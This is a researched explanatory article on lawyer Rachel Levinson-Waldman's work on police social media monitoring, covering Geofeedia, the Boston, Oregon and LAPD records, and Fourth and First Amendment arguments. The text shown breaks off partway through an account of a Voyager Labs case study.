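# Rachel Levinson-Waldman on police monitoring of social media

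## Geofeedia and the spread of monitoring software, 2014 to 2017

Rachel Levinson-Waldman is an American lawyer who studies how police departments monitor social media, what software they buy to do it and what the law allows. She directs the Liberty and National Security Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, according to *Rachel Levinson-Waldman*, her page on the legal site Just Security. She described the first wave of police monitoring software in *Private Eyes, They're Watching You* (2019), an essay in the Oklahoma Law Review. The review's staff drafted the essay from a lecture she gave in October 2018, and she revised it.

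Social media monitoring here means police collection or review of posts, profiles, connections or locations from social media, by hand or with software. In the essay Levinson-Waldman lists four ways of doing it:

- An officer can read public posts, which takes no special tools.
- An officer can set up an undercover account, a profile under a false identity, and send a friend request to someone whose posts are private. If the person accepts, the officer also sees comments from that person's friends, but not private messages unless the officer is a party to them.
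- A department can buy monitoring software, a commercial product that gathers and analyzes posts from many accounts at once.
- Police can use a search warrant to get information about a particular user, including private messages.

Levinson-Waldman writes that nearly every department that answered a survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police read public posts in some form, and about two-thirds used undercover accounts. In the 2016 survey, 70% of 539 departments said they used social media to gather intelligence. This could include departments whose officers only browsed public pages, so the figure doesn't show how many owned monitoring software.

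Monitoring software mostly increases the number of posts police can review. Cohn and Liao (2016) wrote in *Mapping Reveals Rising Use of Social Media Monitoring Tools by Cities Nationwide*, a Brennan Center analysis, that such products could sort millions of posts in minutes and search archives of old ones. They also reported that some vendors claimed their products could detect sarcasm, chart who knew whom and follow people's movements.

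In *Cops Are Watching Your Facebook Feed*, published in The Nation in November 2016, Levinson-Waldman responded to the argument that the posts are public anyway. She argued that using software that supposedly predicts threats from masses of data is very different from reading someone's page, and that people who share things with friends don't expect to be sharing them with police. Nick Selby, a Texas detective, defended such tools. He told NPR's Kaste, in *New Details Emerge On How Police Use Social Media*, that "tools just like that" had helped locate a runaway girl who had taken her father's gun. He also objected to banning search terms, because he might have to search for the word "Muslims" to find someone threatening a Muslim online.

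### How Geofeedia worked

Geofeedia was a Chicago company that started in 2011, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016). Its product depended on data feeds from social media platforms. Anyone without such a feed who wanted posts in bulk had to "scrape" them, or copy them with an automated program, which the platforms' terms forbade. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, described what each platform supplied to Geofeedia. Instagram supplied a stream of public posts, with any location the user had attached. Facebook supplied a ranked feed of public posts mentioning a given topic, hashtag, event or place, a service it meant for media companies and brands. Twitter, through a subsidiary, supplied a searchable database of public tweets, though not its complete feed.

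The customer then narrowed this material by place, keyword or both. An analyst could draw a perimeter on a map and see what people were posting inside it. The software ran saved searches continuously and sent an email alert whenever it found a match. Baltimore-area police also archived posts in a "secure data warehouse", according to a Baltimore Sun report that the radio station WEAA quoted. Geofeedia claimed 500 law enforcement and public safety clients.

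Much of what the public knows about Geofeedia comes from public records requests. In the summer of 2016 the ACLU sent requests to 63 California police departments, sheriffs and district attorneys. Ozer (2016), in *Police Use of Social Media Surveillance Software Is Escalating*, reported that 20 agencies, 40% of those that had replied, had acquired monitoring tools, many within the past year. The Washington Times (2016) reported that by October 11 the count was 21 of 52, with 13 using Geofeedia. No agency produced a policy limiting how its officers could use the tools, and Ozer found no sign of public notice or a vote by lawmakers.

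The documents included Geofeedia's sales pitches, and Ozer wrote that its marketing materials referred to unions and activist groups as "overt threats". A representative suggested that police in San Jose, California, watch the "Ferguson situation", the protests about 2,000 miles away in Missouri after a police officer killed Michael Brown in 2014. Within days of acquiring the product, San Jose police were using it to monitor South Asian, Muslim and Sikh protesters closer to home. In a July 2016 email, another representative told the Sacramento County district attorney's office that "monitoring for protests and investigations" was bringing in prosecutors as customers. Levinson-Waldman quotes the email and concludes that the company was in effect focusing on largely lawful protesters. Her conclusion goes slightly beyond the email, which also mentions investigations, but the other pitches also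 suggest a focus on protesters.

There is weaker support for the essay's claim that Geofeedia boasted it could create an unlimited number of fake accounts to watch private users. Levinson-Waldman cites Cagle's post, but the version published by the ACLU's Southern California affiliate does not mention fake accounts. Cohn and Liao say that "some companies" let police create undercover accounts, but do not name them.

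Geofeedia said in a statement that it had "clear policies and guidelines to prevent the inappropriate use of our software", including protections for free speech.

### Boston, Baltimore and Oregon

Boston is the best-documented case because the ACLU of Massachusetts obtained the police department's alerts, which Eledroos and Crockford (2018) reviewed. Boston police tried Geofeedia for two weeks in January 2014 and two more that November, then paid $26,698 for service from January 2015 to May 2016. About 15 employees had access, mostly analysts at the city's fusion center, an office where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. They could search within a radius of 15 kilometers.

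During the November trial of the software, while protesters were marching over the decision not to indict the officer who killed Brown, the analysts tracked "protest", "Ferguson" and "#blacklivesmatter". The posts they collected included one about inequality in Boston by Tito Jackson, a sitting city councilor. Under the paid contract, they mainly tracked a category they named "Islamic Extremist Terminology", which produced about 67% of the alerts. It included "ISIS", but also everyday Arabic religious words such as "ummah", meaning community. One alert flagged an invitation to Muslims to join a charity walk against hunger. The analysts also tracked "#muslimlivesmatter". Levinson-Waldman dates this to 2016, but the sample alerts concern a February 2015 attack on a Copenhagen synagogue.

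The department handed over about 1,900 email alerts, the source of Levinson-Waldman's figure of nearly two thousand posts. Eledroos and Crockford found none that appeared to link a user to terrorism or other violence. They judge the tool useless, except that it may have contributed to some arrests for reckless driving, because police also tracked young people who rode dirt bikes in the city. The alerts do not show what the analysts did next, including whether they investigated anyone or passed posts to other agencies.

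The contracts themselves attracted no notice. The fusion center's director asked Geofeedia to keep a renewal under $10,000, because a larger one would have to go out to bid, which would "create additional risks". All three contracts came in below that line. (Boston police have been developing policies on social media use since February 2022, but had not finalized them when the Brennan Center reported on the department's monitoring of young people.)

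Geofeedia is the main source for what happened in Baltimore. In April 2015 Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died of injuries sustained in police custody, and protests and then riots followed. Spin reported that Geofeedia wrote a "case study" of the episode about the Baltimore County police, who were helping the city force, and sent it to police in Glendale, California. According to Technical.ly's *Police worked with social media company to track protestors during unrest* (2016), the company said it had volunteered to draw perimeters around key locations, set up alerts and forward posts to a county detective's team. It also said police had used facial recognition to arrest people with outstanding warrants "directly from the crowd".

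Levinson-Waldman's essay presents the facial recognition arrests as fact, as do Cohn and Liao and the Brennan Center's *Baltimore Public Records Request* (2020). But the claim comes from a vendor's advertisement quoting a satisfied customer, which is not enough evidence that the arrests happened. David Rocah, an ACLU lawyer, was more careful when he told CBS News, "If that's true, that's appalling and terrifying." Levinson-Waldman was also more careful in The Nation, where she attributed the point to the company. There is little reason to doubt the perimeters and alerts, which were standard features.

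Baltimore's city police had their own Geofeedia contract and said they used the software for protests, parades and holiday celebrations. In neighboring Howard County, police used it during a 2016 flood to find people who needed help. Los Angeles police were customers too.

The Oregon case involved a different product, Digital Stakeout, and the essay misidentifies who was using it. Levinson-Waldman writes that police in Salem, the state capital, were using software that flagged the civil rights director of the Oregon Department of Justice for tweeting "Black Lives Matter". The search came from inside his own department. The state hired an outside lawyer to investigate, and Walker (2016), in *Investigation Report*, found that an agent at the department's fusion center ran the search on September 30, 2015, while testing the software on a free trial. The agent searched for "#blacklivesmatter"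 together with a hashtag insulting the police, and limited the search to Salem. That limit may explain the essay's error, since the director's complaint, as the ABA Journal's *Monitoring of my Twitter account showed racial bias* summarized it, also described a search of posts in Salem.

The search turned up tweets by the director, Erious Johnson Jr., including one with the logo of the hip-hop group Public Enemy, which shows a man in crosshairs. The agent mistook the man for a police officer and wrote a memo headed "Possible threats towards law enforcement by DOJ employee". The department's chief counsel recognized the logo from a colleague's description on October 8, but the memo was still passed up to the attorney general. None of the tweets attached to the memo contained the abusive hashtag.

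Walker found that the agent had not set out to target Johnson and had seen only public posts. The search still violated federal regulations and an Oregon statute, which bar this kind of unit from collecting information on people's political views unless the information relates to criminal activity and there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. Walker concluded that both apply even during a software test. The attorney general halted the department's use of such software and later fired the agent, whom an arbitrator reinstated with back pay. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state paid Johnson $205,000 to settle his lawsuit without admitting fault.

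### The 2016 map

In November 2016, the Brennan Center published a map of cities, counties and police departments that had spent at least $10,000 on any of eight monitoring products: Geofeedia, Media Sonar, Snaptrends, Dataminr, DigitalStakeout, PATHAR, Meltwater and Babel Street. The data came from a procurement database called SmartProcure, press reports and records requests. The map included 151 jurisdictions. According to Dwoskin's Washington Post article *Police spend millions of dollars to monitor social media of protesters, suspects*, they spent about $4.75 million in total. That is an average of roughly $31,000 each.

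Published spending figures conflict for the biggest buyers. Levinson-Waldman wrote in The Nation that the Florida Department of Law Enforcement had spent nearly $200,000 over two and a half years. Dwoskin put the agency's spending at roughly $70,000 over three years.

In the 2019 essay, Levinson-Waldman reports that only 18 of 157 jurisdictions, about 11%, had published policies on using social media monitoring to view or gather data. Most other accounts of the map give 151 jurisdictions, the number at launch. Cohn and Liao said they planned to keep adding to the map, so the extra six are probably later additions. A department without a published policy may still have had an internal one. The Brennan Center later looked at hundreds of departments and found that about half had published policies, many of them seriously deficient.

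Purchase records can overstate or understate how much police monitored social media. A purchase does not prove use. Most of the orders came from city or county governments rather than police departments, and a city can use some of these products to manage its public image, so some places on the map may never have monitored anyone. But SmartProcure had data only from governments that opted in or answered its requests, and the map left out federal agencies, schools and fusion centers. Faiza Patel, who co-directed Levinson-Waldman's program at the time, called the numbers "massively understated".

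The individual cases suggest Patel was right about the undercount. Oregon's search was done at a fusion center during a free trial, so there would have been no purchase to find. Boston was tracking Black Lives Matter before it paid Geofeedia anything. Tulsa, Oklahoma, spent $3,500 on Snaptrends in 2014, well under the map's threshold.

### The platforms' bans

The platforms acted after the ACLU shared its findings with them. Facebook and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on September 19, 2016. A Facebook spokesman said Geofeedia had used the data in ways that "exceeded the purposes for which they were provided", according to Government Technology's *ACLU Concerns Over Police Surveillance*. Twitter already banned the use of its data to "investigate, track or surveil" users. It had tightened Geofeedia's contract that February and later sent a cease-and-desist letter, but it ended Geofeedia's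 access only after Cagle published his findings on October 11.

The platforms then adopted broader bans that prohibited developers from using platform data for surveillance. Levinson-Waldman dates these bans to the fall and winter of 2016, though the article she cites for Facebook's is from March 2017. The bans quickly affected the industry. Snaptrends laid off its whole staff and closed, and Geofeedia laid off half of its staff.

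The bans applied to software companies, not to police. As Levinson-Waldman points out, officers could still read public profiles and search by hand for hashtags or places. Undercover accounts and warrants did not depend on developer access either.

The bans had gaps even for software. Dataminr, an official Twitter partner, gave police in Washington, D.C., 40 free licenses in January and February 2017, and officers used them to search for terms such as "riots", StateScoop reported. Police in Corvallis, Oregon, subscribed to DigitalStakeout in July 2016, months after the state's justice department had stopped using it. A researcher at Oregon State University who obtained their search logs found that the product still used Twitter's data after Twitter had barred surveillance uses. When the researcher asked, Twitter said it was working with the firm on "carefully reviewed and approved Use Cases".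 In Corvallis, a search for drug activity used words like "snow" and "party", and mostly caught tweets about weather, beer and children's parties.

Levinson-Waldman wrote in 2019 that such tools were "now largely no longer available to law enforcement". That was probably too strong, given Washington and Corvallis. She also thought the business was too lucrative to "dry up entirely", and pointed to Babel Street, which was offering police its analysis of public posts instead of the raw data. That prediction has held up better. In a later records request, the Brennan Center wrote that several companies were still gathering data from Facebook, Instagram and Twitter and selling it to police across the country.

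## The constitutional argument of "Private Eyes, They're Watching You"

In the last part of the Oklahoma essay, Levinson-Waldman asks whether police violate the Constitution when they monitor social media. The argument takes up only about four pages of the essay, which began as her October 2018 lecture. She had already made most of this argument in much more detail a few months earlier, in a Howard Law Journal article titled *Government Access to and Manipulation of Social Media* (Levinson-Waldman, 2018).

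Levinson-Waldman begins by claiming that no federal law limits how police use social media and that, as far as she knows, no state or local law does either. This claim is too broad, since the Oregon search, for example, violated both federal regulations and a state statute. But neither is specific to social media, and she looks to the Constitution for a more general limit.

### Two obstacles under the Fourth Amendment

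The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, and police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. If police conduct doesn't count as a "search", the amendment doesn't require a warrant or any grounds for suspicion. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a wiretapped phone booth, courts have mostly decided what counts as a search by asking whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning that the person expected privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Levinson-Waldman writes in the Howard article that it is "something of an uphill battle" to argue that people have such an expectation for information they share online.

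One obstacle is the rule that police may watch what people do in public. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen the car. A public post looks similar, and in 2012 a New York City judge compared posting a tweet to screaming out of a window.

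The other obstacle is the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. It has roots in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966). The union leader Jimmy Hoffa had talked freely in his hotel suite with Edward Partin, who was secretly reporting to a federal agent. The Court held that the amendment did not protect Hoffa's "misplaced confidence" in Partin. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it applied the same reasoning to a customer's bank records. Levinson-Waldman argues that later courts have read *Miller* too broadly, because the justices had stressed that the checks were commercial instruments, not confidential communications.

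Lower courts have applied the doctrine to social media. In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), an informant who was the suspect's Facebook friend let the government see the suspect's profile. The judge accepted that privacy settings show a user wants to keep posts private, but found that the suspect's expectation of privacy ended when he shared posts with friends, who were free to pass them on. The essay cites *Meregildo* and a New Jersey case for the view that someone who accepts a disguised officer's friend request takes the same risk. *Meregildo* is weak support because it concerned a friend who informed on the suspect, not an officer with a false identity.

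### From GPS trackers to posts

Levinson-Waldman's reply can be broken into steps:

1. Police may watch what anyone can see in public, but doing so for long used to be expensive. Officers had to tail a car in person, so they did it only when a case seemed worth the effort.
2. Technology can remove that cost. It can also produce a record so complete that it reveals things no passerby would notice, such as a person's religion or political ties.
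3. Gathering such a record can therefore be a search, even if every item in it was public.
4. Social media monitoring is also cheap, hard to detect and revealing. An officer at a desk can follow many people's posts, hashtags and connections at once.
5. So at least some social media monitoring is a search, and police would generally need a warrant for it.

Steps 2 and 3 rest mainly on two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car without a valid warrant and recorded its movements for a month. "Private Eyes, They're Watching You" says "a plurality of the Court" ruled that police can't use a tracker this way without a warrant. This is wrong, and the Howard article describes the ruling correctly. A majority of five justices ruled against the police because attaching the device was a physical trespass. Five justices also raised the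 concern about cheap, detailed tracking, but in two concurring opinions, by Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor. Sotomayor was also part of the majority.

The Court decided *Jones* on the ground of trespass, and police who read social media posts do not trespass. The part of *Jones* that supports Levinson-Waldman's argument was not the basis for the decision.

*Carpenter v. United States* gave Levinson-Waldman firmer support in June 2018, too late for the Howard article but before the lecture. The Court held that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because a phone creates these records automatically, so the user hasn't really chosen to share them. In the essay, she calls this "a chink in the armor" of the doctrine, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the reasoning applies to social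 media.

Step 4 is the weakest because the police had to create the record of Jones's movements, whereas a public profile is already a record that its owner made for other people to read. The comparison works better for monitoring software. Here Levinson-Waldman borrows a point from the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who compared network analysis to the heat sensor in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), where the Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. Network analysis similarly extracts facts that are in the data but that nobody could see without the tool. For example, it can use thousands of accounts to chart who knows whom, even though none of the users posted that chart.

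The essay suggests that the argument might even cover what Levinson-Waldman calls "retail" monitoring, in which officers look at accounts without such software. This claim is much harder to defend, at least for public pages, where an officer sees only what any visitor could see.

### Sondra Arquiett and the disguised friend

In 2010, after the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had arrested Sondra Arquiett on drug charges, an agent impersonated her on Facebook. The agent built a profile in her name with photos from her phone, then sent friend requests to wanted fugitives. Levinson-Waldman writes that some of the photos showed Arquiett's children. Murillo, Rosenberg and Rebuck, in *Undercover Policing in the Age of Social Media*, describe the children as her son and niece.

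Arquiett sued, arguing that the profile put her in danger by making her look like she was cooperating with investigators. The DEA settled for $134,000 according to the Howard article, or "a little over $100,000" according to the essay. Facebook told the agency that its rules against impersonation applied to law enforcement too. The Justice Department promised a review, but Levinson-Waldman wrote in 2018 that it had not yet updated its policies on online investigations.

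She uses the case to test how far *Hoffa* extends. Under *Hoffa*, anyone who confides in a friend takes the risk that the friend will inform the police. The people who accepted "Arquiett's" request may have taken that risk with the real Arquiett, but someone else was reading their messages. Levinson-Waldman points out that Partin could pass himself off as a loyal union man but could never have convinced Hoffa that he was Hoffa's brother. Online, an agent can impersonate someone the target knows, and the target loses the chance to judge the person face to face.

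This is a good argument when an agent impersonates someone the target knows. The Court stressed in *Hoffa* that Partin was in the suite "by invitation", and in a case like Arquiett's the invitation was meant for someone else. The argument is less convincing for the more common undercover account, which belongs to an invented stranger, because someone who accepts a stranger's request has little basis for trusting the name on it. The settlement left the question open, and the lawsuit might not have resolved it anyway, since Arquiett was not one of the people deceived.

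Other writers would go further. Cahn (2022), in *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Cop*, argues that nobody truly consents to police surveillance by accepting a friend request, and that accepting one also exposes the user's friends. He wants legislators to ban fake police accounts entirely. Mund, in *Social Media Searches and the Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, argues that the Fourth Amendment should apply whenever agents use covert tactics to get into private pages, but acknowledges that under existing law users have no reasonable expectation of privacy even in password-protected pages.

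Courts have mostly sided with the police. Murillo and colleagues describe a case from New Castle County, Delaware, in which an officer watched a man through a fake Facebook profile for nearly three years. The police gave no specific reason for starting, and the man said they were retaliating for a video he had posted about them. They arrested him after a photo of a gun on his nightstand appeared on his account, and he received a 15-year sentence for illegal possession. The Delaware Supreme Court found no Fourth Amendment violation. Courts in Delaware and New Jersey have also allowed fake profiles that broke the platforms' rules.

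### The First Amendment and what a plaintiff must show

A First Amendment claim does not require an expectation of privacy, so it can cover public posts. In the Howard article, Levinson-Waldman writes that the First Amendment and the Fourteenth, which guarantees equal protection of the laws, "may have far more to say" than the Fourth when police choose whom to watch by religion, politics or other protected traits. She cites *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court described social media as one of the most important places for exchanging views. But *Packingham* concerned a law that kept certain people off social media, so it doesn't necessarily bar police from reading what people post there.

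Getting into court is harder, because a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged an Army program that collected information on civilian protests. They described a chilling effect, in which people say less or avoid groups and events because they fear being watched. The Court held that this "subjective chill" was not enough without "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

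Levinson-Waldman relies on *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015) to get around *Laird*. After the September 11 attacks, New York police had watched mosques, Muslim-owned businesses and student groups. The plaintiffs said they had gone to mosque less often and avoided discussing their faith in public, and organizations said they had lost members. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let them sue. It distinguished *Laird* because these plaintiffs objected to discriminatory surveillance, not merely to the existence of a surveillance program.

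From these and related cases, she draws several ways in which someone might challenge social media monitoring:

- **Discrimination.** The plaintiff must show that a trait such as religion was "a substantial factor" in how police treated people. Proof of hostility is unnecessary, and a sincere concern for public safety does not by itself defeat the claim.
- **Retaliation.** The plaintiff must show that police were responding to protected speech or a complaint. In *Anderson v. Davila* (1997), the Third Circuit upheld an order against police in the Virgin Islands who had put a former employee under surveillance after he complained of discrimination.
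- **Another concrete harm.** Examples would be losing a housing benefit, or facing prosecution for an unrelated offense, because of political associations that police found online.

*Hassan* was only a preliminary win, because the court let the lawsuit go ahead without ruling that the police had broken the law. The Howard article is also inconsistent about what the case requires. Levinson-Waldman writes that showing racially based surveillance is enough for standing, but later that the surveillance "still has to inflict a concrete harm".

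The difference would matter in a case like Boston's. The analysts' tracking of everyday Arabic religious words looks like good evidence of discrimination, but people who didn't know police were collecting their posts could hardly have changed their behavior in response. Retaliation would have been hard to prove in Oregon, because Walker found that the agent hadn't set out to target Johnson.

### The objection that users choose to post

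The main objection to the Fourth Amendment argument is that nobody has to post publicly. Levinson-Waldman addresses this objection in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The Brennan Center's reprint, *Closing the Social Media Surveillance Loophole*, is dated March 2, 2026, so the original appeared by then.

Levinson-Waldman concedes that social media differs from the phone location data in *Carpenter*. That decision relied on the fact that phones share location automatically and that modern life practically requires a phone. Social media, she writes, is "voluntary by its nature" because people choose whether to join, what to post and which groups to belong to. As a result, courts have had "little constitutional foothold" for limiting how the government looks at public posts or uses alias accounts.

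She then renews two of her earlier arguments. The first is that commercial tools, increasingly using artificial intelligence, make it almost effortless to gather and analyze nearly unlimited data about someone, which she thinks violates the Fourth Amendment under *Jones*. This partly answers the objection, because Jones also chose to drive on public roads, and five justices still thought that a month of tracking invaded his privacy. But many social media users publish something like a log of their trips, which drivers don't do.

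The second argument is about disguise. She writes that Hoffa would have been suspicious if he had found himself confessing to a 4-foot-11 woman with a Canadian accent and a Disney tattoo. But an online account could belong to anyone, so it "strains belief" to call its operator an invited guest. This extends the point about Arquiett to every alias account, though the point is weaker for accounts of invented strangers. She adds that some courts have begun to recognize the difference "in limited ways".

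Recent rulings on large-scale surveillance support her argument more. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down a Baltimore police program that watched the city persistently from the air. That precedent helps her because much of what a plane can record is already in public view. More recently, a federal district court in Virginia wrote that a system combining data from many sources would probably raise constitutional privacy issues. But it upheld the license plate readers at issue, which recorded cars only at separate moments and did not "reveal the whole" of anyone's movements. Monitoring software that combines years of posts from many accounts looks more like the combined system the Virginia court described than the cameras it allowed.

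The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026, almost four months after her post. The decision suggests that she may have conceded too much about voluntary services. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of a suspect's location data from Google. The government argued that he had shared it by choice, since Google's Location History was an optional feature that only about a third of account holders used. The Court held that getting the data was still a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they don't lose their rights by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She also limited *Knotts* to rudimentary technology. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts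 serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information.

The majority did not discuss social media posts, and its reasoning may not extend to public ones. Kagan wrote that location data is "not truly shared" because users don't want a third party to see or use it. People who post publicly usually want others to see what they wrote. The reasoning fits private messages and drafts stored on a company's servers much better. Posts limited to friends are in between, and the police can still learn about those from a friend under *Hoffa*.

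Several justices doubt that collecting this kind of data is a search. According to NC Criminal Law's summary, Alito argued in dissent that the third-party doctrine should have decided the case. He emphasized that the suspect had opted in, that the data covered a short period and that it centered on a public place. Most of those points would apply more strongly to a public post. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but wanted to base it on property rights, and he asked why following someone digitally for an hour or two invades privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. Levinson-Waldman would answer that software can follow thousands of people at once, while an officer can tail only one.

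## What the Los Angeles police records showed, 2020 to 2025

Police departments rarely publish what their monitoring software does or how they use it, though both help determine whether it violates anyone's rights. On January 30, 2020, the Brennan Center used California's public records law to request the Los Angeles Police Department's (LAPD) records on social media monitoring. The department sent two documents in February, both already public. It sent one more on March 12 and closed the request.

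The department clearly had more records, because its response left out material that other requesters had already obtained or that news stories had mentioned, according to the Brennan Center's guide to the files, *LAPD Social Media Monitoring Documents* (2021). The Center sued in Los Angeles Superior Court on November 17, 2020. The department started releasing more records about four months later, and the Center ended up with twelve sets totaling over 10,000 pages. In *LAPD Case Sheds Light On Agencies' Social Media Monitoring*, Poggio (2022) reports that Selina MacLaren, one of the Center's outside lawyers, called the lawsuit crucial. She had an interest in saying so, but the increase from three documents to over 10,000 pages supports her claim.

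### Field interview cards and fake accounts

LAPD officers use field interview cards to record details of people they stop or question, including people they don't suspect of a crime. In May 2015 Charlie Beck, then the chief, told officers to include people's social media and email accounts. His successor, Michel Moore, urged officers in July 2020 to fill in the cards diligently, and said supervisors would check them "for completeness and validity". The Brennan Center reviewed the cards of 40 other cities and found none that asked for social media accounts, though it said details were sparse.

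The department defended the practice the day after the Center published its findings in September 2021. KFI AM 640's *LAPD Responds To Report On Practice Of Monitoring, Collecting Social Media* quoted the department's statement that account names can be "critical pieces of contact information", because people now communicate through social media as often as by phone or email. The department also said the cards help officers remember interviews and stay in touch with people who can help solve crimes.

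This explanation is reasonable for a witness who answers messages but not calls, but it doesn't cover everything the department did with the cards. KFI AM 640 also reported that the department loaded them into Palantir, a data analysis system where officers could look up someone's movements, personal relationships and arrest records. Fox News reported that Moore called the information on the cards "one of the most important tools" for solving crime. Levinson-Waldman saw "real dangers" in police having such easy access to information that identifies people's accounts, according to TheGrio's *LAPD officers instructed to collect social media accounts of civilians they encounter* (2021).

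She overstated the practice in 2022 when she wrote that the LAPD had a history of collecting this information from "every person they stop and interview on the street". The instruction applied when an officer completed a card, not at every stop. The department told the Brennan Center that it doesn't track how many cards officers complete or how many people the cards describe, so nobody knows how many people the instruction affected. People could also refuse to answer an officer's questions for a card, as the city's inspector general pointed out in an October 2020 audit.

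The records also include the department's rules on undercover accounts. The guidelines for its anti-terrorism intelligence section distinguish between two kinds of activity that use a "Fictitious Online Persona":

- "Online Undercover Activity" means ongoing, interactive communication with an identified person or group as part of a terrorism investigation. Officers need the department's approval for it.
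- "Online Investigative Activity" appears to cover everything else, and officers don't need approval. For example, they can use a false identity to develop profiles of people or assess threats.

Oversight therefore depends on sustained conversation rather than deception. The department's general guide to social media was similarly permissive. Dwyer and Levinson-Waldman (2021), in *Meta Fires a Warning Shot Against Police Surveillance*, wrote that it let officers create fictitious personas for "research" without documenting them or asking a supervisor. In a training video, the department urged officers to set up a "dummy account" before looking for information on Facebook. The Brennan Center says the video also insinuates that Black men who dress professionally in court are gang members "in real life".

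Poggio wrote that officers "routinely" created fake accounts. The guidelines and the video show that the department allowed and encouraged this, but not how often officers did it. An audit might have shown that, but the department told the Center in April 2021 that it had not audited its social media monitoring. It also refused to release any records of warnings or discipline, calling them confidential.

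### What the department bought, tried and was offered

The Los Angeles files contain a lot of sales correspondence, and it is easy to mistake a sales pitch for a purchase. The Brennan Center's *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies* mentions a single demonstration for the LAPD in May 2016 under the "known clients" of Babel Street. Poggio's table, which credits the Center, then lists the department as a user of Babel Street's product. The documents support a more limited account:

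| Product | Purchase, trial or pitch | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Geofeedia | Purchase | 2014 to 2016, with money from the private LAPD Foundation |
| Media Sonar | Purchase | 2021, with a federal counterterrorism grant |
| Voyager | Trial | July to November 2019 |
| ABTShield | Trial | October and November 2020 |
| Skopenow | Trials | Several between November 2018 and July 2020 |
| Dataminr | Trials | Spring 2016 and August 2019 |
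| Babel Street | Pitch | Demonstration in May 2016 |
| Cobwebs | Pitch | Price quote in October 2020 |
| DigitalStakeout | Pitch | Emails about a grant that the department did not pursue |

In February 2020, an officer told Cobwebs that the robbery and homicide division couldn't afford its product, but that the department might want it for the 2028 Olympics. Knock LA later reported in *LAPD Is Using Israeli Surveillance Software That Can Track Your Phone* that the department was using it.

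The Geofeedia documents contain a list of search terms for the LAPD's Community Relationship Division. The list includes "#BlackLivesMatter", "#SayHerName", "#fuckdonaldtrump" and the names of Sandra Bland, who died in a Texas jail after a traffic stop, and Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old whom Cleveland police shot dead. These terms would mostly find people discussing politics and police violence. The list doesn't show what officers did with the results. The department stopped using Geofeedia after the company lost its Facebook and Twitter data.

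Media Sonar promised "a full digital snapshot of an individual's online presence", including the person's connections and other online identities, and claimed to draw on more than 300 data sources. The LAPD applied for the grant to look for signs of terrorism before an attack, but its application also mentioned handling critical incidents "whether criminal or terror based". The Brennan Center says the department confirmed buying licenses in 2021 but had not signed a contract as of that June, so the purchase probably came later in the year.

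The ABTShield trial produced the most data. EDGE NPD, the Polish company that made ABTShield, marketed it as a way to detect disinformation. The department chose six topics: civil unrest, American policing, domestic extremism and white nationalism, election security, "potential danger", and the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, which mattered to the city's large Armenian population. The department and the company then drew up keywords together. According to the Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets from Users Nationwide*, the system couldn't handle the volume on the first day, so EDGE NPD limited the feed to 10,000 tweets per topic per day.

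The company still sent an average of about 70,000 tweets a day. Privacy International's *LA police trials market research software to search social media* describes a free 40-day trial, but the spreadsheets the Brennan Center compiled cover 28 days, from October 25 to November 21. At 70,000 a day, that is about 1.96 million tweets, which matches the Center's total of almost 2 million. EDGE NPD said it had collected some 200 million in all, so the police received around 1% of them.

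Just 20 keywords produced slightly over 75% of the matches, and the Center describes them all as extremely vague. The "civil unrest" list included "protest", "solidarity" and "lives matter". "Blue Lives Matter", a slogan supporting police, was on a separate list, so the Center infers that "lives matter" was mainly meant to find Black Lives Matter posts. In an email that supports this, an officer wrote that "MANY legitimate voices" used the phrase but that it was "wise" to include it, because Russian buyers had aimed some Facebook ads at Black communities before the 2016 election. That might justify studying particular accounts, but not a keyword search, which can't distinguish a Russian account from a real protester.

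The department also asked EDGE NPD to track specific accounts. The Center identified at least three. Two belonged to anti-fascist groups, and the third posted protest updates from police scanners and civilian reports. The company collected 1,467 of their tweets.

Adam Scott Wandt, who teaches public policy at John Jay College of Criminal Justice and has trained police in social media monitoring, defended the general practice to Poggio. He said the good done by watching public forums for threats far outweighs any harm to "a few individuals" who feel less free to speak, though he conceded that monitoring has treated racial groups differently. The police had good reason to look for threats in the weeks around the 2020 election. An officer praised ABTShield as a "powerful tool" for judging whether online content was reliable, but the Center found nothing in the records to show how it judged reliability,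 and the department did not purchase it.

### Voyager and Bahgat Saber's friends

Voyager Labs made bigger claims. It told the LAPD that its software could reconstruct closed Facebook profiles and groups from public information, collect data without leaving a trace, and identify the people "most invested in a given stance: emotionally, ideologically, and personally". It also sent the department a case study, dated March 2020, about Bahgat Saber, a Muslim Brotherhood activist in New York. Saber had urged his followers to deliberately infect Egyptian consular staff with Covid-19. The Brennan Center's accounts of the case study show how Voyager got from his Facebook page to calling other people threats:

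1. Voyager extracted information from the public profiles of Saber's nearly 4,000 Facebook friends and put it in a searchable dataset. It had no reason to suspect those people of a crime.
2. It concluded that it couldn't label any of the friends an extremist threat.
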